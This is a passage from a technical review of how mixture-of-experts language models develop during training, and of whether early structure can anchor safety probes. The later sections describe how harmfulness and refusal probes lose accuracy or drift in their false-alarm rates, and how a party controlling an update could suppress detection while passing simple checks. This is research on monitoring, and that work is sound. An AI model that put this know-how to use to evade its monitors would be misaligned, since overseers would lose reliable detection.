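where *τ* sets the unit of time. The term in brackets is what remains to be learned, and it reaches zero when *a* equals *s*/*d*. The factor *a* in front makes learning slow at first, because the update to each weight is proportional to the other weight. Starting from a strength of *a*<sub>0</sub>, the solution is

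$$a(t)=\frac{s/d}{1-\left(1-\frac{s}{d\,a_0}\right)e^{-2st/\tau}}$$

Suppose an expert has to learn two functions, one with *s* = 4 and one with *s* = 1. Both start at a strength of 0.01, and *d* and *τ* are 1.

| Time | Strength of the function with *s* = 4 | Strength of the function with *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 2.01 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 | 3.99 | 0.17 |
| 2.3 | 4.00 | 0.50 |
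| 4 | 4.00 | 0.97 |

A mode reaches half its final strength at

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{d\,a_0}-1\right)$$

which gives 0.75 for the stronger function and 2.3 for the weaker one. At time 1.5, the expert has practically finished learning one function and has barely started on the other. Its route has been the same throughout.

The formula also shows how a changing route would distort these dates. If the path opens for only half as many inputs, *s* and *d* both halve. The final strength stays the same, but the mode takes twice as long to reach half of it. With a learned router, a function might therefore appear late only because the expert received few relevant tokens early on.

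### How neurons can change rank without a change of route

The same equation can reproduce the kind of reordering that Zhou and colleagues found among OLMoE's neurons. Suppose an expert has one neuron for each of two functions. Function A responds to a common input and needs only a small output. Function B responds to a rare input and needs a large output. A neuron's typical contribution is its strength times the typical size of its input, or *a*√*d*.

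| | Function A | Function B |
|---|---|---|
| Input variance, *d* | 4 | 0.25 |
| Correlation with the desired output, *s* | 4 | 2 |
| Final strength, *s*/*d* | 1 | 8 |
| Typical contribution at time 1 | 1.94 | 0.26 |
| Typical contribution at the end | 2 | 4 |

At time 1, neuron A contributes about seven times as much as neuron B, but by the end it contributes only half as much as B. No token has changed experts, and neuron A has hardly changed since time 1. A change in the ranking of neurons can therefore mean that the expert has added a function rather than reorganized its existing ones.

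### Limits of the linear theory

The exact solution requires modes that don't interact, so the starting weights have to line up with the modes, and the correlations for different paths have to share the same directions. Saxe and colleagues found that the theory was still a good approximation in simulations that started from small random weights. It also closely predicted the error curve of an ordinary nonlinear network on exclusive-or, a simple task that no linear network can solve.

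The staggered timing requires small starting weights. When the networks started from large random weights, the error fell along smooth exponential curves, with no distinct stages, and the networks learned the training task without forming shared internal representations. It is unclear whether an expert in a large language model is closer to the small-weight case or the large-weight case.

Two other simplifications matter more for tracing mechanisms. The theory keeps the inputs to a path fixed, whereas an expert's inputs change while the layers below it are learning. The theory also assumes that each mode grows to its final strength and stays there. It can therefore explain why one expert would acquire functions at different times, but not why the expert would lose one, as an attention head did in Wang, Hoogland and colleagues' experiments.

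The theory gives a reason to expect the layers around an expert to settle before the expert does, because weights that belong to many paths learn faster. In one task, each of *M* groups of inputs had its own first layer, and all shared a hidden layer. The shared weights changed √*M* times as much as the separate ones. In OLMoE, attention layers process every token, while each expert processes one in eight on average. Nobody has established this effect for a transformer, but if the same logic holds, an expert's inputs would become fairly stable while it was still learning, which would make the expert a better reference point.

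### A proof for nonlinear experts

Liao and Kyrillidis (2025), in *Guided by the Experts*, proved that learning is also staggered in an MoE model with nonlinear experts and a trained router. A fixed "teacher" model produces the correct outputs, and a "student" model with more experts learns to reproduce them. Both have the form

$$f(x)=\sum_i \pi(v_i\cdot x)\;\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$$

Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is the router row for expert *i*, and *w<sub>i</sub>* contains the expert's own weights. The sigmoid *π* turns any score into a weight between 0 and 1, and *σ*(*z*) = *z*³ − 3*z* makes the expert nonlinear. The routing is "soft", meaning every expert runs on every input and the router only adjusts how much each one's output counts.

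With random inputs of sufficiently high dimension, the student learns the teacher's experts one after another. When a router row and its expert's weights both reach a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with their counterparts in the teacher, the pairs the student has not yet learned still have a similarity close to zero. In a simulation with 5 teacher experts and 25 student experts, each teacher expert ended up with exactly one matching student expert.

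This extends the idea of staggered learning beyond linear networks, but only to differences between experts. Each expert in the proof has only one direction to learn, so it can't learn two functions at different times.

The proof is also relevant to the order in which routers and experts mature. In it, a router row and its expert reach their targets over the same period, and Liao and Kyrillidis describe the expert as guiding the router. Chen and colleagues proposed the opposite order for large models, with routes settling while the experts are still immature. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because under soft routing an expert can learn from every input from the start, whereas an expert in a model like OLMoE learns only from the tokens it receives.

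### Experts with routes fixed by token identity

Some language models have had fixed routes throughout training. *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2021) replaced the learned router with a lookup table that assigns each token in the vocabulary to one expert. "Tuesday" would go to the same expert in every sentence, but the vector that the expert processes would still vary with context.

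They reasoned that a learned router makes an expert's task harder, because the expert must learn to handle its tokens while the set of tokens keeps changing. They compared hash routing with a Switch Transformer, which learns its routes, on a large collection of Reddit discussions. The table gives perplexity on held-out text (lower is better). A dense model with about the same computation per token scored 24.90.

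| MoE layers and experts | Learned routes | Hash routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 64 experts | 23.65 | 23.16 |
| 1 layer of 128 experts | 23.52 | 22.89 |
| 5 layers of 16 experts | 23.00 | 23.21 |

Experts can still learn something useful when their routes are fixed. A hash-routed model would get a perfect score on every measure of routing stability before training begins, when its experts are still random weights. The experts then do all their learning over the next 100,000 steps, while the routes stay constant. Stable routes alone are therefore no evidence that an expert's function has formed.

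Fixed routes alone don't explain the improvement over the dense model either, because the route also has to carry some information about the token. When Roller and colleagues assigned experts by a token's position in the text, the routes were just as fixed, but perplexity was 25.07, slightly worse than the dense model's.

Fixed routing doesn't have to group similar tokens to work well. Random assignment scored 23.22 (lower is better), almost as good as an assignment that balanced the load, while sending tokens with similar vectors to the same expert scored 23.90. With a vocabulary of 8,008 tokens and 64 experts, random assignment gives each expert about 125 unrelated tokens. This supports Lasy and colleagues' view that one expert can serve a collection of unrelated features. It also makes a hash-routed expert a poor place to look for a single, easily described mechanism.

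These comparisons measure how well the finished models predict text, so they don't show whether neurons settle earlier in hash-routed experts than in experts with learned routes.

Much larger models also use hash routing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by DeepSeek-AI, describes two models, one with 284 billion parameters and one with 1.6 trillion. Both use hash routing in their first several layers, where the previous version had dense feed-forward networks, and learned routing in the later layers.

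DeepSeek-V4's hash-routed layers are unusually useful for developmental research because a given token has the same experts at every checkpoint, and few layers below them can alter its vector. OLMoE's first layer is a poor reference point because its learned routes settled slowly. To study how the experts in DeepSeek-V4's hash-routed layers develop, outside researchers would need checkpoints from throughout pre-training, not just the finished models.

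### A prescribed router for eight languages

Hash routing ignores what tokens have in common. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) instead prescribed routes that should suit the data in *MoE Routing Testbed*. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic, chosen mainly because their scripts are easy to tell apart. The main model had one layer with 32 experts, and each token used four, so each of the eight languages could have four experts to itself.

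Digits, punctuation and many names occur in several languages. To identify such tokens, the researchers trained a classifier to predict each token's language and treated a token as generic if the prediction was wrong or uncertain. Their reference router sent each language-specific token to the four experts assigned to its language, but could send generic tokens to any expert. It could still learn how much weight to give each of the four experts for a language-specific token.

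The reference router gave the lowest prediction error when it prescribed routes for about half of the tokens, and at that setting it beat all the learned routing methods tested. Prescribing routes for every token gave the worst result. So a good fixed assignment doesn't limit how well experts perform, but it shouldn't prescribe routes for tokens that don't belong to one group.

Falke and colleagues also measured how learned routing compares with the reference. Their "routing purity" is the largest share of an expert's tokens that comes from one language, averaged over the experts. An expert with 90 Thai tokens and 10 Hindi tokens has a purity of 0.9. Purity and a measure of how evenly the model used its experts both levelled off after 25 to 30 percent of training.

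This is further evidence of early settling, but only at the level of languages. If two Thai experts exchanged half their tokens, both would still have the same purity. Purity also doesn't measure what the experts compute. The reference router would be a good setting for studying that, because a researcher would know in advance which tokens should go to which expert and could compare the same experts with and without prescribed routes.

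### Overfitting behind settled routes

The closest experimental evidence on whether stable routes also keep functions stable comes from models with learned routers. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained dense and MoE models with 80 million to 1 billion active parameters to study what happens when developers run short of text and repeat their training data. Within each size, they kept the total amount of training text constant and varied how often it repeated.

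MoE models overfitted more, meaning they improved on the training text while getting worse on new text. The table shows results for the smallest models, where the MoE version had 64 experts and used four per token. The held-out figures are averages over eleven collections of text.

| | Training loss | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, no repetition | 4.57 | 4.81 |
| Dense, 32 repetitions | 4.27 | 5.48 |
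| MoE, no repetition | 4.26 | 4.46 |
| MoE, 32 repetitions | 3.17 | 6.32 |

Jha and colleagues suspected that settled routes were part of the cause. If an expert receives the same small part of the data every time the text repeats, it has fewer distinct examples to learn from than a dense network and can memorise them more easily.

They checked how early the routes settled by running 16,384 tokens of web text through checkpoints saved every 200 steps. For each checkpoint, they counted how many tokens had the same top expert as at the previous one. Agreement was near chance at step 200, about 60 percent at step 400 and above 95 percent by the end. They place step 400 at 10 percent of training. (The batch size and token budget they list would give a run of only about 1,500 steps, which would put it closer to a quarter.)

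Because this comparison is between neighbouring checkpoints, small changes could still have added up over the run. The falling learning rate would also make neighbouring checkpoints more alike anyway.

Repeating the data made routes slightly more stable up to about 16 to 32 repetitions, beyond which the router seemed to destabilise. But routes settled early in every configuration, even without repetition, so early settling can't cause overfitting by itself, although it may worsen the effect of repeated data.

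#### How much the model depends on each expert

The researchers removed one expert at a time from each finished model and measured how much the loss on held-out text rose. They call this increase the expert knockout cost and use it to measure specialization.

Going from no repetition to 32 repetitions multiplied the median damage from knocking out an expert by 1.1 in models with 16 experts and by 2.3 in models with 128. The models therefore depended more on individual experts after repetition, especially when they had many experts.

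If knocking out an expert raises the loss a lot, the expert may have a narrow function, but it could also be a generalist that handles many tokens. The heavily overfitted models also predicted new text much worse before any expert was knocked out, so the same disturbance may affect their loss differently. The size of this increase is better evidence that the experts' roles differ between models than of what those roles are.

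#### What dropout changed

Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, sets randomly chosen values in the network to zero during training so that the model can't rely too heavily on any one of them. In the models with 200 million active parameters, it greatly reduced overfitting and lowered the knockout cost at every level of repetition.

Jha and colleagues conclude that dropout did this without affecting how settled the routes were. They therefore suggest that overfitting depends mainly on the functions the experts learn, not on the routing. If so, two models can have equally settled routes while their experts learn different functions, and a measure of routing stability would not distinguish them.

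The routing part of this result is less certain than the rest. The main text reports less stable routes with dropout at 64 repetitions, the caption of an appendix figure reports more stable ones, and the conclusion reports no effect. Checkpoints in these runs were also 1,000 steps apart, so the comparison is coarse. The effect is probably small, since the descriptions disagree even about its direction.

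Other interventions support the general conclusion. Randomly removing whole expert outputs during training reduced overfitting about as much as dropout did, but adding noise to the router's input had no clear effect on performance.

The researchers measured the effects of knocking out experts only at the final checkpoint, which is the main limitation for tracing mechanisms. They compared experts in different models rather than following the same expert through training. The results show that settled routes don't determine what experts become, but they don't show how much a particular expert changes after its routes settle.

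### Swapping an expert between checkpoints

A direct test would be to move an expert from an early checkpoint into a late one and see whether it still works. Hash routing would make the result much easier to interpret. With a learned router, the early expert might fail only because it now gets some tokens it had never received, and the swap could also change the routes in higher layers. Neither can happen if every MoE layer uses hash routing.

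The researcher would choose a function, such as closing LaTeX braces, and measure the late model's loss on the relevant tokens in three conditions: with its own expert, with the early expert, and with no expert in that place. The share of the expert's contribution that the early version recovers is

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{early}}}{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{late}}}$$

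Suppose the loss is 1.0 with the late expert and 2.0 without it. If the loss is 1.1 with the early expert instead, recovery is 0.9, and the early expert already did nearly everything the late model needs from it. If the loss is 1.9, recovery is 0.1. A loss of 2.4 would give −0.4, so using the early expert would be worse than having no expert there. The score is meaningful only if removing the late expert clearly changes the loss, since otherwise the denominator is close to zero.

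Low recovery could mean that the expert changed, that the rest of the model changed, or both. The reverse swap, which puts the late expert into the early model, helps separate these possibilities.

| Early expert in the late model | Late expert in the early model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works nearly as well as the late expert | Makes little difference | The function was already in place at the early checkpoint |
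| Works much worse | Improves the function | The expert learned the function later, and the rest of the model could already use it |
| Works much worse | Makes the function worse | The expert and the rest of the model changed together |
| Works much worse | Makes little difference | The expert changed, but the early model couldn't yet supply or use what the function needs |

If the expert and the rest of the model seem to have changed together, the researcher should correct for any rotation of the token vectors and repeat both swaps. If the expert then works, its function probably stayed the same. If it still fails, the change involves more than rotation, but it could be in the form of the inputs rather than in the expert's function.

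Repeating the test for many pairs of checkpoints would show when recovery becomes high for each function. The linear theory predicts that these times will differ. For example, an early version of the expert might close braces as well as the late one but recover little of another function on the same route.

To find out how much the routes matter, a researcher could train three otherwise identical models: one with hash routing, one with a learned router, and one with a learned router frozen partway through training, as in StableMoE. The third is important because hash-routed experts receive arbitrary collections of tokens and may develop differently from experts trained with a learned router.

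If experts change as much after the freeze as they do with a router that keeps learning, then reorganization inside experts doesn't depend on changing routes. That would support Zhou and colleagues' interpretation of their neuron rankings. If experts change much less after the freeze, token exchanges probably account for a good part of the turnover, and settled routes would be better anchors than those rankings suggest.

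Researchers can already approximate the swap using OLMoE's public checkpoints by holding the routes fixed during the test and counting only tokens that go to the expert at both checkpoints. Earlier route changes would still have affected what the expert learned, so models trained with fixed routes would give a clearer answer.

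## Detecting safety-relevant structure early in training

Settled routes would be most useful for AI safety if they let a developer find an unwanted mechanism early in training and monitor it as training continues. This requires that the mechanism exists early, that it sits in experts researchers can identify, and that a detector fitted early stays accurate. The evidence for early structure is good for concepts such as harmfulness but poor for behaviour such as refusal. Researchers have linked safety behaviour to particular experts only loosely, and only in finished models. Detectors often still rank examples correctly after a model is updated, but they can raise many more false alarms.

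Safety-relevant structure can take several forms. A model may represent harmfulness, so that its activations differ between a request for a poison and a request for a recipe. It may represent whether a statement is true. It may have a refusal direction, which makes it decline a request when its activations point far enough in that direction. Deception is harder to define, because a deceptive model's statements differ from what it represents.

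*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compares the activations of two models as they judge factual statements under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. In every case, a simple classifier could predict from the activations whether the model was about to answer "True" or "False". The results suggest, but do not prove, that a deceptive instruction changes which answer the model selects without changing its knowledge of the fact. To detect a lie, a truth detector would therefore have to be combined with a check of what the model goes on to say.

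A probe is a classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property of the text from the model's activations. Kendiukhov warns that the model may not use the information a probe finds, and that a powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model.

### Concepts appear early in pre-training

In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tracked five safety-relevant properties (reliability, toxicity, privacy, fairness and robustness) across 360 checkpoints of a dense model with 7 billion parameters. For each property, they fitted a new linear probe in each of the 32 layers at every checkpoint. Probe accuracy rose during an initial phase of pre-training and then fluctuated for the rest of it.

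Some of these tests measured less than their names suggest. In the robustness test, the probe had to recognise sentences in which Qian and colleagues had randomly changed the case of 5 percent of the letters, but a model can represent these changes without being robust to them. They also fitted a new probe at each checkpoint, so high accuracy at two checkpoints doesn't mean that the information was in the same place at both.

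Another of their experiments is more informative about persistence, because it shows that a direction from the middle of pre-training could still influence the finished model. They took the checkpoint halfway through pre-training, subtracted its average activation on untruthful examples from its average on truthful ones, and added the resulting vector to the activations of the fine-tuned chat model. A combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 0.37 to 0.68, compared with 0.66 when they took the vector from the chat model itself.

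*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found usable directions much earlier. The study covered 17 pre-training checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, a dense model, and four traits: malice, sycophancy, rudeness and humour. At each checkpoint, the model continued stories about a character with the trait and stories about a character with the opposite trait. The difference between the average activations for the two sets gave a "persona vector", which should strengthen the trait when added to the model's activations.

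Working vectors existed by 0.22 percent of pre-training. The vector for malice reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end. The vectors may have formed earlier than these dates, because the method only works once the model can write coherent text. A vector for malice shows that the model can portray a malicious character, but not that it tends to act like one.

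Some concepts appear later. In the small models studied in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), a linear representation of truth emerged abruptly after about 7,500 batches, long after the models had memorised their training facts. A probe for truth fitted after memorisation but before the representation emerged would have failed.

### Refusal mostly appears in post-training

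OLMo-3 is useful for comparing concepts with behaviour because its developers released checkpoints from both pre-training and post-training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, used these checkpoints to track a set of three directions that separate moral from neutral text, and the direction that separates requests the model refuses from those it answers. The table also includes the persona vectors from Moskvoretskii and colleagues.

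| Structure in OLMo-3 7B | Earlier version | Later version | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral content | Step 1,000 | End of pre-training | 0.869 |
| Moral content | End of pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | 0.757 |
| Persona vectors | Earliest usable checkpoint | End of pre-training | About 0.3 |
| Refusal | Base model | Finished assistant | 0.155 |

The refusal direction has only a weak precursor in the base model. Over the last 13 pre-training checkpoints that Reblitz-Richardson examined, the precursor's similarity to the later refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. This is above chance, since two unrelated directions would have a similarity of about 0.012, or up to about 0.07 if they followed the usual variation in the activations. But the precursor settled into its own final form over these checkpoints without developing towards the refusal direction.

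Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rotated the moral directions by about 40 degrees. A similar rotation of an existing refusal direction would have left a similarity of about 0.76, so SFT would have had to rotate that direction much further to reduce the similarity to 0.155.

Cosine similarity to the final direction can't settle whether an early direction works. The earliest persona vectors had a similarity of only 0.3 to their final versions but still influenced the finished OLMo-3 assistant. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) provides useful confirmation because it tests function directly. In that study, the base OLMo model rarely refused harmful requests and had no working refusal direction. A working direction was present after SFT, and the directions at later stages stayed closely aligned with it.

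A detector fitted during pre-training could therefore show that a model recognises harm, but not whether it will later refuse. The two are connected. In Reblitz-Richardson's experiments on OLMo-3, refusal depended mainly on whether a request seemed harmful and much less on broader moral content. However, the causal test used only 42 pairs of requests, and in Llama refusal did depend on broader moral content.

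Refusal forms mostly during SFT, the post-training stage when Instella's routes and neuron rankings changed most. This makes settled routes harder to use as a reference point for tracing refusal. The best evidence on when refusal forms also comes from dense models, which have no separate experts, so it can't show which experts would be involved.

### Safety-associated experts in finished models

Studies of released MoE models usually look for safety-relevant experts by comparing how often the router selects each expert for harmful and harmless prompts. *SAFEx* (2025) applies this kind of method to Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and reports small groups of experts associated with refusal.

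*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) found a much less concentrated pattern. Of Mixtral's 256 experts, the 176 most used accounted for 80 percent of usage on harmless prompts, and the 174 most used did so on harmful ones. Most experts were used about equally for both kinds of prompt, and the differences were subtle and spread over many layers.

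This was a small course project with ten prompts in each group, so it could easily have missed real differences. Small samples can also produce false ones. If routing to each of the 256 experts were the same for both groups, testing each expert at the usual 5 percent significance level would still show a difference for about 13. Anyone who picks experts this way should repeat the selection on new prompts.

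Even a reliable difference in routing may come from the subject of the prompts, because harmful prompts mention weapons and drugs more often and the router may send that vocabulary to certain experts. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) found that routing differences did not reliably identify the experts that carry the refusal signal in gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and OLMoE. Single experts could carry a substantial part of the signal, but how much depended on the layer and the token position, and some of the signal lay outside the experts.

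This result makes sense, because routing statistics describe what an expert receives, while the refusal signal depends on what it adds.

Safety training can also change the router instead of the experts. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning all of an MoE model's weights for safety can seem to work because the routing shifts, even though the experts involved in unsafe answers remain unrepaired. The paper's alternative method first trains only those experts while keeping the routes fixed, then enforces routing consistent with safety-aligned contexts. Fixing the routes in the first step helps because any improvement in that step must come from the experts. Since safety training can shift the routing, a developer who monitors one expert could miss that the router now sends the relevant tokens elsewhere.

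None of these studies traced its experts back through training, and no other published study seems to have done so. OLMoE would be a natural starting point, since Marbut and colleagues studied its assistant version and its pre-training checkpoints are public, though a researcher would have to confirm that both come from the same run. If an expert gained its refusal signal during SFT, the earlier checkpoints could show what it did before, for instance whether it already responded to harmful requests or only to the style of exam questions and instructions.

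### How long a probe stays accurate

A detector can fail even if the structure it was fitted to survives, but the harmfulness probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) did not. Tsatsos fitted them to four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a model trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1. The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' accuracy hardly changed.

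The measure was the AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation. On the prompts used for the main comparison, the AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

A simple model shows why a moderate rotation does so little damage. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ only along one direction, by *δ* standard deviations, and vary equally in every direction. If a probe points at an angle *θ* to that direction, then

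$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *δ* = 3, a perfectly aligned probe has an AUC of 0.98. Turning it by 35 degrees lowers this only to 0.96. A cosine of 0.3, as for the earliest persona vectors, would lower it to 0.74.

In Tsatsos's distilled models, the probes kept 88 to 98 percent of the separation between the two groups, somewhat more than the 82 to 86 percent expected from rotation alone.

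The same arithmetic suggests that an early persona vector can work for steering but still be a poor detector. A researcher steering with a poorly aligned vector can compensate by adding more of it to the activations. Multiplying a probe's score by a constant doesn't improve detection, because it also enlarges the irrelevant variation. Steering with early vectors doesn't always work either. In Apertus-8B, the second model that Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied, malice vectors taken before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

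From the start, Tsatsos's probes also wrongly flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sound harmful in a separate test set. The probes partly detected alarming words, so a stable AUC between models doesn't mean that a probe measures harm itself.

#### A stable ranking with a broken threshold

A probe in use also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts and kept the probe and threshold fixed through 16 public model updates. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. The AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons.

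This can happen if an update raises all scores by the same amount. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean flags 1 percent of them. If every score then rises by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold flags about 15 percent, but the order of the prompts stays the same, and so does the AUC. In the actual updates, the spread of the scores also changed.

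Some updates were less damaging. In the first set of nine comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight. In the second set, it at least doubled in two and fell by at least half in another. The sets differed in both the kind of update and the prompt format, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. A developer can restore the intended rate by scoring harmless prompts with the updated model and choosing a new threshold, without labelling any new data.

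These comparisons all start from a model that had at least finished pre-training. There is less evidence on probes fitted during pre-training, and it concerns a different task, predicting benchmark performance. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes several such probes. One design, fitted to Apertus at step 400,000, still had an AUC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000. The AUC of another, which learns adjustments to particular weight matrices, fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later OLMo-3 checkpoints. The paper explains that the adjustments become obsolete as the underlying weights drift. A probe that depends on the individual neurons of one expert would be vulnerable for the same reason.

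Some directions last longer within safety training. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in each of three finished models, seven or eight refusal directions identified at different stages remained more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. But those models were trained with the paper's own method, and safety training is much shorter than pre-training.

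### A probe on one expert

Suppose a researcher has found an expert that receives many tokens from harmful requests. At an early checkpoint, she fits a probe to the activations of its 1,024 neurons and keeps it unchanged from then on. For comparison, she fits a new probe to the same expert at each later checkpoint, and another to the combined output of all the experts in the layer. The results, with invented numbers, might look like this:

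| Checkpoint | Tokens still sent to the expert | AUC, original probe | AUC, refitted probe on the expert | AUC, refitted probe on the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Middle | 96% | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Late | 95% | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.97 |

At the middle checkpoint, the expert still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but with different neurons, so the original probe no longer works well. By the late checkpoint, the expert has lost most of this information, although the layer as a whole distinguishes the requests better than at any earlier checkpoint. The expert has received nearly the same tokens throughout.

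Suppose the researcher has no labelled requests and can't calculate an AUC. She sees only that 95 percent of the tokens kept their expert and that her original probe now raises fewer alarms. She might conclude that the model has become less sensitive to harmful requests, or that training has removed an unwanted mechanism. The stable routing makes either mistake more likely because it seems to show that she is still measuring the same thing.

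This failure can occur with only two neurons. Suppose neuron 1 has an activation of 2 on harmful requests and neuron 2 has an activation of 0, while both have activations of 0 on harmless requests. The probe reads only neuron 1 and flags a request when the activation is above 1. If the neurons later swap roles, neuron 1 has an activation of 0 on harmful requests and the probe misses them. The turnover that Zhou and colleagues measured among OLMoE's neurons makes such swaps plausible, though they did not test neurons that respond to harmful text.

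A coarser measure of stability would not protect any better, because the layer profiles that Wang and colleagues measured in OLMoE stayed steady even as many of the top neurons were replaced.

Several checks would expose the problem:

| Check | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| Refit the probe on the same expert | Other neurons now carry the information |
| Refit it on the whole layer | The information has moved to other experts |
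| Run the original probe on labelled harmful requests | The probe misses cases it used to detect |
| Run the original probe on harmless requests | The threshold no longer gives the intended false-alarm rate |
| Follow tokens that have left the expert | The router now sends harmful requests elsewhere |
| Remove the information and measure the model's behaviour | The model doesn't use what the probe detects |

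The check on harmless requests takes the fewest resources, but it isn't sufficient. Shire and Kim used stored harmless prompts to estimate how much the false-alarm rate had changed. In their first set of comparisons, across many layers, the check detected 92 percent of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, and it correctly passed 90 percent of the others. In the two-neuron example, however, harmless requests score 0 both before and after the swap, so the probe would pass the check while missing every harmful request.

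Labelled harmful examples would reveal the failure, and they should cover every category of harm the probe is meant to detect. Shire and Kim found that someone who controls a model update could sometimes reduce detection of one category without triggering the checks that need no new labels. A test on labelled prompts from all three targeted categories detected the change.

To check for tokens that have left the expert, the researcher would compare routing with the checkpoint where she fitted the probe, because router saturation requires the final checkpoint. Losing even 5 percent of the expert's tokens could matter if they all came from harmful requests.

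### Choosing where a capability forms

A developer can decide in advance which weights will learn something, instead of searching for the experts that learn it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) introduced a method for controlling which parts of a network each piece of training data can update. The method multiplies the gradients, which determine how each weight changes, by values that depend on the data. A value of 0 prevents a part of the network from learning from the example, and a value of 1 leaves its learning unchanged. Despite its name, the method doesn't choose which experts process a token.

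Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed this into a procedure for removing a capability after training. They divide the weights into a part to keep and a part to discard. For text *z* on the unwanted subject, with learning rate *η* and loss *L*, the simplest form of the updates is

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{keep}}=0,\qquad \Delta\theta_{\text{discard}}=-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_{\text{discard}}}L(z)$$

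If the learning rate is 0.1 and the loss has a gradient of 0.5 for one weight in each part, the weight in the discarded part falls by 0.05 and the weight in the other part stays the same. On text marked as safe to learn from, the procedure sets the discarded part to zero while the model makes its prediction, so the model learns to predict without it. After training, the developer sets that part to zero permanently.

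The original method usually blocked gradients as they passed back through a layer's activations. Shilov and colleagues instead block updates to the weights. They explain that the earlier approach also disturbs learning in all the other weights that depend on those gradients, and still lets some of the unwanted knowledge enter the part of the model the developer keeps.

This removes much of the difficulty with anchors, because the developer knows from the start where the knowledge is supposed to be and doesn't have to rely on routes settling by themselves. The developer can test the result by removing that part of the model and measuring what the model still knows.

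Confining hazardous knowledge to removable experts is harder in a model that has already been trained. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adds removable experts to a pre-trained MoE model and tries to move hazardous knowledge into them. With only the update rule from Shilov and colleagues, the rest of the model scored 68.4 percent on a test of that knowledge. The full method also trains the router to separate hazardous from ordinary text, and masks the removable experts on ordinary text before the router makes its selection. This lowered the score to 64.3 percent.

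The separate results show that routing the tokens matters most. Without router training, the figure was 70.2 percent, slightly worse than with the update rule alone. Without masking, it was 65.9 percent. The rule prevents the original experts from learning more about the hazardous subject, but it doesn't remove what they already know. Removing the new experts also removed knowledge of neighbouring subjects, which helps only if the developer wants that removed too.

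Both approaches require the developer to identify which data teaches the unwanted capability. This is feasible for a subject such as virology but much harder for deception, which a model could learn from novels, news reports and negotiations, or from being rewarded during post-training for answers that only seem correct. The rest of the model can also learn from unlabelled text what the developer meant to confine. For behaviour such as deception, researchers would still have to look for the mechanism after it forms.

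### Using early structure to decide where to look

Supporters of early monitoring can accept that an early probe stops working later in training, because they value early structure for narrowing the search and leaving time to act. Kendiukhov compares analysing a finished model to an autopsy and wants researchers to intervene while unsafe behaviour is still forming. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest intervening in the earliest stages of pre-training, for instance by filtering the data or modifying the gradients, because persona vectors form early and persist through post-training. Their experiments show that the vectors persist, but they didn't test any of these interventions.

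In MoE models, a researcher could arguably use early specialisation to shortlist experts to probe. In the finished OLMoE, about 17 percent of experts held 72 percent of the neurons specific to a domain. If harmful content followed the same pattern, she could refit probes on about 174 experts instead of all 1,024 and still cover most of the relevant neurons. Refitting at every checkpoint would account for the turnover inside those experts.

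The shortlist is a reasonable way to decide where to run tests that take a lot of compute, such as removing experts one at a time or estimating their learning coefficients. Relying on it to find something dangerous is risky, because 28 percent of the neurons would lie outside it. A probe on the token vectors after each layer takes little compute and covers all the experts, so she could use the probe to notice a change and then use the shortlist to investigate it.

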